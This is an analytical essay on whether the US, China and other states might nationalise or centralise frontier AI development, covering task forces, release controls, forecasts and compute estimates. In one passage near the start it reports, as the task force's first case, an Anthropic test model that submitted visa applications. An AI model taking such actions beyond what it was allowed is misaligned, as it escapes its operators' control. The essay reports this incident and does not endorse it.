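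On the same day, the president ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The term now covers any AI system in official American documents, so its use doesn't mean the government expects AI far beyond human ability.

Five days later the president announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The president said the task force would coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead, but The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes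 that he didn't say what powers it would have. One purpose was to avoid too much regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes the opening business:

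- The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models.
- Michael will build a system through which developers give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).
- Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord.

The leaders warned companies that late or inadequate reporting "will not be tolerated". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But according to the White House, no new laws or rules came up at the meeting. It isn't clear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning, although Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gives some idea.

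### Checking the signs

| Sign | Closest event by early December 2026 | How close it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that AI decides national power | The Genesis order describes a race for global technology dominance | Partway. It doesn't say the winner would keep its lead |
| A budget | The Genesis order, which sets none | Not close |
| One responsible official | Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force | Partway. He coordinates, but has no announced power to command |
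| Directed compute | The Genesis Mission pools federal computing | Covers the government's own machines, plus whatever companies offer |
| Restrictions on staff | The June letter barred foreign nationals from two models | Slightly. It lasted 19 days and was aimed at access to the models |
| Bans on rival training runs | The June restrictions on release | Not close. Both companies could continue training |

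When the president announced the task force, he wrote that many people considered AI bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. This suggests that he expects AI to have large effects, but not that he expects them soon or believes the first country to develop AGI will stay ahead.

The change in who is responsible for AI policy may be more significant. In June, Axios described at least five officials with influence over it. Lutnick had just gained influence through his letter to Anthropic, and Cairncross was complaining that Bessent's Treasury had become too involved. Clayton now chairs one group that reports to the president. However, responsibility is still more divided than in the Manhattan Project, where General Groves oversaw both the factories and the laboratories. The energy secretary and the president's science adviser are responsible for the Genesis Mission, so different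 people oversee the government's computing programme and its dealings with the developers.

The government may also lack the staff for a bigger role. The Brennan Center reported in June that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the bodies responsible for testing models, had lost a third of its staff and had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since the president took office.

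### Steps towards control, or substitutes for it

People who expect a national project can point out that each measure has given the government something it would need for one. The National Security Agency is learning to test frontier models before their release. The Commerce Department has shown that it can get a model withdrawn by sending a letter, and OpenAI has shown that a leading developer will change its plans when asked. The intelligence chief now leads a task force that wants reports of every serious incident. This looks a lot like the early stages of the escalation the Cairo Review predicted. After another serious incident, officials might demand a say over training as well.

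But the same measures might make a national project unnecessary. Officials worried about hackers can delay a dangerous model for a few weeks while banks and utilities fix their software. They don't need to merge OpenAI with Google to do that. If companies also report incidents promptly and the Pentagon gets the models it wants through contracts, the government has most of what it's asking for without paying trillions of dollars or running a research laboratory.

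The administration also has a commercial reason to stop there. In July 2025 it created a programme to sell American AI abroad as a package of chips, models and other tools. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that suddenly cutting off foreign users from the best models had already undermined that strategy. Keeping the best models inside a secret project would do far more damage.

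A rough calculation shows how much depends on which of these arguments you believe. Suppose you start with a 10% chance that the US will have a national project by the end of 2028. You think the government would restrict the release of some model in 90% of the cases where a project is coming and in 60% of the cases where it isn't. Seeing such a restriction should then raise your estimate to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

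If you think release restrictions are a substitute for a national project, you might swap the 90% and the 60%, and your estimate would fall to about 7%. (All these percentages are invented.) Either way, the events of June shouldn't change your estimate much. An order that diverted private chips to a government project would be much stronger evidence. If you expected to see one in 50% of the cases where a project is coming but only 2% of the others, it would raise your estimate from 10% to about 74%.

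The events since June fit the substitutes argument slightly better. When the safety failures became more alarming in September, the government asked the companies to police themselves, and the new task force began with a report and a warning system. It didn't move on to training runs or chips. But this period is short and covers only one president, and the June letter shows how quickly the administration can abandon its hands-off policy when a particular model frightens it. Someone who thinks a much worse incident is likely could reasonably give this evidence little weight.

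Congress could make the substitutes more durable by writing them into law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with public disclosure and court review. A president with that power would have less reason to improvise. However, S. 2938, the Senate bill on evaluating AI risk, would also have officials draw up options for nationalisation.

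### Who wants nationalisation

In a question-and-answer session on X around the time of the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, Altman said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". In the full answer, which Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reproduces, he added that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory, and that close partnership between governments and AI companies was very important. So he wasn't predicting nationalisation or asking for it. He didn't say whether he'd accept a project led by one of OpenAI's rivals, which is probably the harder question for any chief executive.

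In the same session, someone asked whether OpenAI's contracts would require it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. Katherine Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said no: "We control which models we deploy". Four months later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, has warned Silicon Valley that the industry will be nationalised if AI companies threaten to take everyone's white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. Sacks has also warned the companies about nationalisation, but he fears it would fuse corporations with the government. Some of the companies' staff already object to closer ties with the government. About 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter urging their bosses not to let the government use their models for domestic mass surveillance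 or for killing without human oversight.

The clearest demand for nationalization on the left comes from the journalist Spencer Ackerman. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs shouldn't control. When readers took this for a call for a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and suggested using the Defense Production Act. Current law offers little basis for such a seizure and would require compensation. The proposal is also much more radical than Bernie Sanders's bill.

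The people making these calls on the left mostly want to take wealth and power away from the owners, and beating China is incidental. If they succeeded, the government might end up owning a set of companies that developed AI more slowly. Opponents of nationalisation are just as firm. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every technological revolution produces demands for central control, always for much the same reasons. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Mike Masnick mocks Republicans for supporting state shareholdings after years of calling Democrats socialists. Nationalisation has supporters and opponents on both the left and the right, but the supporters want such different things that they would find it hard to agree on a law.

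Polling on AI regulation is only indirect evidence of whether the public would support a national project. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Someone who gave that answer could strongly oppose state ownership or could want it as well.

### How the forecasts have done

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project by 2027 or 2028 is still the best known. In Situational Awareness, he also predicted that the mood in Washington would become sombre around 2026 or 2027 and that a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site.

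He deserves credit for expecting the national security agencies to become closely involved with frontier models by about now, when many people would have found this far-fetched. The rest of his forecast isn't due yet, but little of it has begun. The companies he expected to merge signed a one-page accord, and on the same day OpenAI launched many new products while reporters were reading Anthropic's leaked share prospectus. Anthropic's stock market listing has since made a merger more expensive and given the company a source of money other than the state.

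The United States still has time to start a national project by the end of 2028, which is about 25 months away. Roosevelt authorised full-scale factories less than 15 months after hearing the British findings on the atomic bomb, but he didn't have to negotiate with companies worth trillions of dollars. A president would probably need to decide by late 2027 for a real project to be running by the end of 2028.

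In one of the two endings of the AI 2027 scenario, consolidation happens suddenly. Around the end of 2027, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the leading developer's American rivals and sell most of their chips to that developer, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. This would be a clear case of directed compute. In a scenario like this, the most important signs could all appear within a few weeks, so their absence in December 2026 is only mildly reassuring.

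Cheng and Katzke forecast that officials would try lesser measures for some years before centralising AI development. This forecast has held up best so far, though it was also the least likely to be wrong.

Anyone who uses a prediction market or forecasting site should read its questions closely. A question about whether the US will "nationalise" an AI company could resolve as yes if the government rescued a bankrupt developer, but as no if the Pentagon directed every large training run through contracts. A better question would be: "Before 1 January 2029, will the US government direct the use of more than half of the AI chips of at least three of the five leading American developers, under a single programme?" People would still disagree about what "direct" means.

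The task force's recommendations, due in February, should provide some evidence before then. If it recommends better incident reporting and a permanent testing process, that would fit the idea that release controls are enough. If it instead asks for authority over training runs, or for money to reserve private chips, the case for expecting a national project will be much stronger.

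## How China and other states would go about it

The Chinese government could take over an AI company much faster than an American president, who would have to rely on a broad reading of a law from 1950. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so they are very unlikely to make the government give a company back. But The Cairo Review argues that China is further from formal nationalisation than many Americans assume, because Beijing can already get most of what it wants from companies it doesn't own.

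### The tools Beijing already has

Communist Party rules call for a branch in any workplace with three or more full party members, and company law requires private firms to accommodate one. A branch doesn't normally run the business, but it lets officials communicate directly with the managers. The state can also buy a very small stake with special rights. In 2021 state-backed investors bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats.

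The Chinese government has a say over release because, since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. American officials improvised something similar for two companies in June 2026. The Chinese rule doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own research, so it has the same gap as most American release controls.

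The government also influences who gets compute. Its regulators reportedly told large technology companies in 2025 to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, which pushed them towards Huawei's. The agency that supervises the biggest state-owned firms is pressing them to invest in computing, and government departments can favour particular developers when they buy AI services. In early 2025 officials also reportedly advised leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States, and DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports.

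The Cairo Review calls all this "state steering" and argues that a takeover would put it at risk. The best Chinese developers rely on talented young engineers, open research and fierce competition between cities. In official documents, the government promises better pay, easier movement between companies and institutes, and support for private firms, which suggests it knows it can't just order people to do frontier research. A nationalised developer could lose its best staff and fall behind even with privileged access to state compute.

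This is an inference from policy documents, and Beijing has hurt successful companies before. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant from selling about $37 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to begin, and they later fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion. But the government left both companies in private hands, so the episode fits the steering argument fairly well.

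### What would make Beijing go further

The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harder measures under five conditions:

1. One company or model becomes indispensable but resists official guidance, especially on military or security uses.
2. A model causes a serious safety or political incident, such as a major cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, or large-scale unrest.
3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
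4. American or allied developers cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
5. Beijing loses control of compute, for example because its leading developers rely on foreign data centres or foreign investors.

Even then, it would probably start with stricter licensing, compulsory access for officials, control over who gets compute, and partnerships with state-owned firms or national laboratories. Officials could also limit foreigners' access to Chinese models or instruct a company directly. The state would turn to formal nationalisation only if all these measures failed.

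The fourth condition depends mostly on the United States. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override national security. Anthropic has also placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese developers are as deeply involved with their own military. If Washington launched a national project, Beijing could easily conclude that the condition had been met.

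American policy also affects the fifth condition. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology (Pensalwar, 2026, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*). If the rule stops Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, Beijing would have less reason to worry about losing control of them. But the companies would compete harder for chips inside China, and officials might want to decide who gets them.

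China could probably centralise faster than the US once its leaders decided to, but they would still need a reason, and it isn't obvious that they would decide sooner. Much of China's policy is about getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, and a government that mainly wants widespread use has little reason to take chips away from the companies providing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* and similar American writing assume that leaders will see advanced AI as a route to dominance, but Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that official priorities and industry's constraints have both pushed Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress.

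### Two bombs, one satellite

The best argument that Beijing could pool its resources quickly is that it has done so before. Chinese officials often praise the programme known as "two bombs, one satellite", whose "bombs" are usually taken to mean nuclear weapons and guided missiles. China's leaders decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1955. The Soviet Union helped at first but withdrew its experts in 1960. In 1962, the leadership set up a committee under Premier Zhou Enlai that could give orders across ministries, and it settled many of the programme's disputes over people and materials. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched a satellite in April 1970.

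China was very poor when it developed its first atomic bomb, and it continued the work through a famine that killed tens of millions of people. This shows how much a determined leadership could make the country sacrifice. But the bomb took nearly ten years, and, as with the Manhattan Project, the state was the only customer and had no private industry to take over.

China's attempt to build its own chip industry is a closer comparison. The government set up a national investment fund in 2014, and local governments added their own money. The chipmaker SMIC has since made much more advanced chips than many foreigners thought possible without the best Dutch machines. But a multibillion-dollar factory project in Wuhan collapsed without producing anything commercially, and in 2022 anti-corruption authorities investigated several people who had run the national fund. After 12 years of state backing,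 chips are still China's main shortage in AI development.

### How many chips Beijing could pool

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power each building could use, then worked out which Huawei chips were on sale when the buildings opened. They estimate the site's computing capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site. They found only two other Chinese data centres that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

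Horinger is also much less energy-efficient than Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), its computing equipment uses about 170 megawatts, or 2,100 watts per H100 equivalent, compared with about 850 at Colossus 2. China can probably tolerate this because it has plenty of electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the US. China therefore has over 40% of the American data-centre capacity, a much higher ratio than it has for chips.

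Estimates of China's share of world compute vary a lot, partly because they measure different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China's share at 15% and the US share at about 75%, based on the locations of known AI supercomputers. Epoch AI later estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and said the share had been falling. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's.

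Epoch AI's 5% is about 1 million H100 equivalents out of 20 million, but it leaves out smuggled chips, which could change the figure substantially. Pensalwar says $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At about $35,000 per H100 equivalent, that would be around 0.3 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a much higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips. At 830 to 1,400 watts per H100 equivalent, that would be 1.1–1.8 million, more than the 1 million Epoch AI counts.

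| What Beijing pools | Millions of H100 equivalents | Compared with what OpenAI used at the end of 2025 | Compared with what Google owned at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in Epoch AI's count | 1.0 | 57% | 20% |
| The same, plus $10 billion of smuggled chips | 1.3 | 74% | 26% |
| The same, plus 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled chips | 2.1–2.8 | 119–161% | 41–56% |

The last two rows overstate China's relative position, because they include chips smuggled in 2026 but leave out the chips OpenAI and Google have added since 2025. Even so, no plausible amount of smuggling would have given a pooled Chinese project as many chips as Google alone.

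Under the assumptions used earlier for an American project, a million H100 equivalents could do a training run of about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is roughly 17 times the compute used to train Grok 3, but a twenty-seventh of what 27 million H100 equivalents could do. A Chinese run would probably be smaller, because Huawei's chips may not perform as well as their rated speed suggests.

### Why pooling could still matter

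A country with less compute can partly make up for it by concentrating what it has. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that the US and China both divide their chips among many companies and uses, so China could catch up, or even lead, if it concentrated its chips better. In the paper's scenario, China has 15% of the world's compute and in 2026 starts gathering two thirds of that into a single national effort.

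Two thirds of 5% is a much smaller number, but that doesn't defeat the argument. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025, which would be around 0.9 million H100 equivalents based on its year-end total. A Chinese project that used every chip in Epoch AI's count, and stopped serving customers, would have had slightly more than that.

Pooling would also give any Chinese developer much more computing power. Everlyn and colleagues report that the largest tenant leases about a fifth of China's data centre capacity. If it also has a fifth of the AI chips (a guess), a national project would have five times as many. At fourfold growth a year, that equals about 14 months of growth. Wang thinks American developers are six to nine months ahead, so a Chinese project might briefly catch up if the US didn't respond.

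It would then have trouble staying there, because China makes so few chips. In congressional testimony from June 2026, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents in 2026, about 1–2% of what the US would. (Nvidia's B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.) Somala and Bye (2026) are less pessimistic in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, but still expect Huawei to produce only roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia.

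China's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories make more memory. But by then Nvidia should also get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

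Money is less of a problem. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese capital spending on AI will double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026. That is around 0.7% of China's GDP, a larger share of GDP than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. The total is also not far below the cost of the hypothetical $200 billion programme in RAND's exercise.

### A national network for computing

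China is already building something a bit like the infrastructure for a national project. The Chinese government's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), the five-year plan for 2026–2030, has a chapter on the efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data. The Cairo Review reports that the plan covers government purchases of computing services, the leasing of compute, and national "monitoring and dispatch", which means tracking spare capacity and sending work to it. In October, the party commission responsible for cybersecurity and information technology issued a more detailed plan. Yicai's *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026) reports that this second plan calls for faster construction of a "national integrated computing network", coordinated with the supply of electricity.

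Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026) describes a centre in Zhengzhou with tens of thousands of Chinese-made AI chips. Customers in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen send it data over fast links and get the results back. It also connects to a national system that schedules work across regions and types of chip. An executive of the company that runs the centre says that moving work between centres and smoothing out peaks in demand raised utilisation from below 50% to full load. The figure is the company's own, but China's compute is indeed split into many "islands", because regions mostly built their own data centres to their own standards.

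The network is meant to let any business buy computing as easily as electricity. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) reports that Chinese AI use passed 140 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in March, over 1,000 times the level two years earlier. Serving those users involves millions of small jobs, which can run on separate machines. Training one model across Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia and Nvidia chips in Guizhou would be much harder, and a dispatch system doesn't help with that.

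The network could still be very useful to a future project because Chinese officials would already have much of the information about where the chips were and who was using them. American officials would have to collect it first. Chinese officials could also start gradually, by giving one developer first claim on spare capacity without announcing a national project.

### States without a frontier developer

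Britain, the European Union and the Gulf states have no frontier AI industry of their own to consolidate. Almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the US in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes the roles of Britain and Germany as marginal. France has Mistral, but its models are not at the frontier. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American, and so are most of the chips it uses. If the British government seized the London office, it would gain some excellent researchers, but they could leave.

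For these governments, a national project could mean a public computing centre, a joint project with other countries, or an agreement with a foreign developer.

Public centres are the simplest to set up. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. That is about 0.3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of that year. In April 2025 the European Commission set out larger plans, for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, supported by a €20 billion fund. If each chip is worth 2.5 H100s, all five would have about 1.25 million H100 equivalents, slightly more than Colossus 2 has now.

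Governments can use centres of this size to support scientists, test models for dangers, and run open models for hospitals or ministries, but not to compete with OpenAI. A government that owns the chips can also keep essential services going if a foreign supplier cuts it off.

A joint project could be bigger, but its value depends on who joins. A purely European one would still have far fewer chips than any of the leading American companies, although its members could share the cost of research and testing. In an allied project like the one Forethought designed, European members would get votes and part of the encrypted weights, but only if the US government agreed to give up some control. Europe could bargain over access to ASML's chipmaking machines, but threatening to withhold them would be drastic and would hurt European companies too.

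The Gulf states can offer money and energy. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates and American companies announced a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as a user of the first gigawatt. One gigawatt could support around 900,000 H100 equivalents, at about 1,100 watts each. But the chips need American export licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, which is only about as much compute as Horinger has.

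A Gulf government could physically seize chips on its own territory. It would then probably lose its supply of new ones, and it wouldn't get the latest models unless their weights were stored on the site in a form it could use. Hosting a data centre gives a state some influence over the owner, but much less than owning a developer would.

Access agreements are the cheapest way to get the best models. Britain signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and its AI Security Institute tests leading models. But an American company can promise only what its government allows. The June 2026 order against Anthropic shut out British and Emirati users along with Chinese ones. If the US pooled its chips in a national project, foreign customers might be among the first to lose their share.

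Open models protect a government against losing access to a foreign model, because nobody can withdraw weights it has already downloaded. A cautious government could buy the best American model for everyday work and keep enough chips at home to switch to an open model, which would be somewhat less capable.
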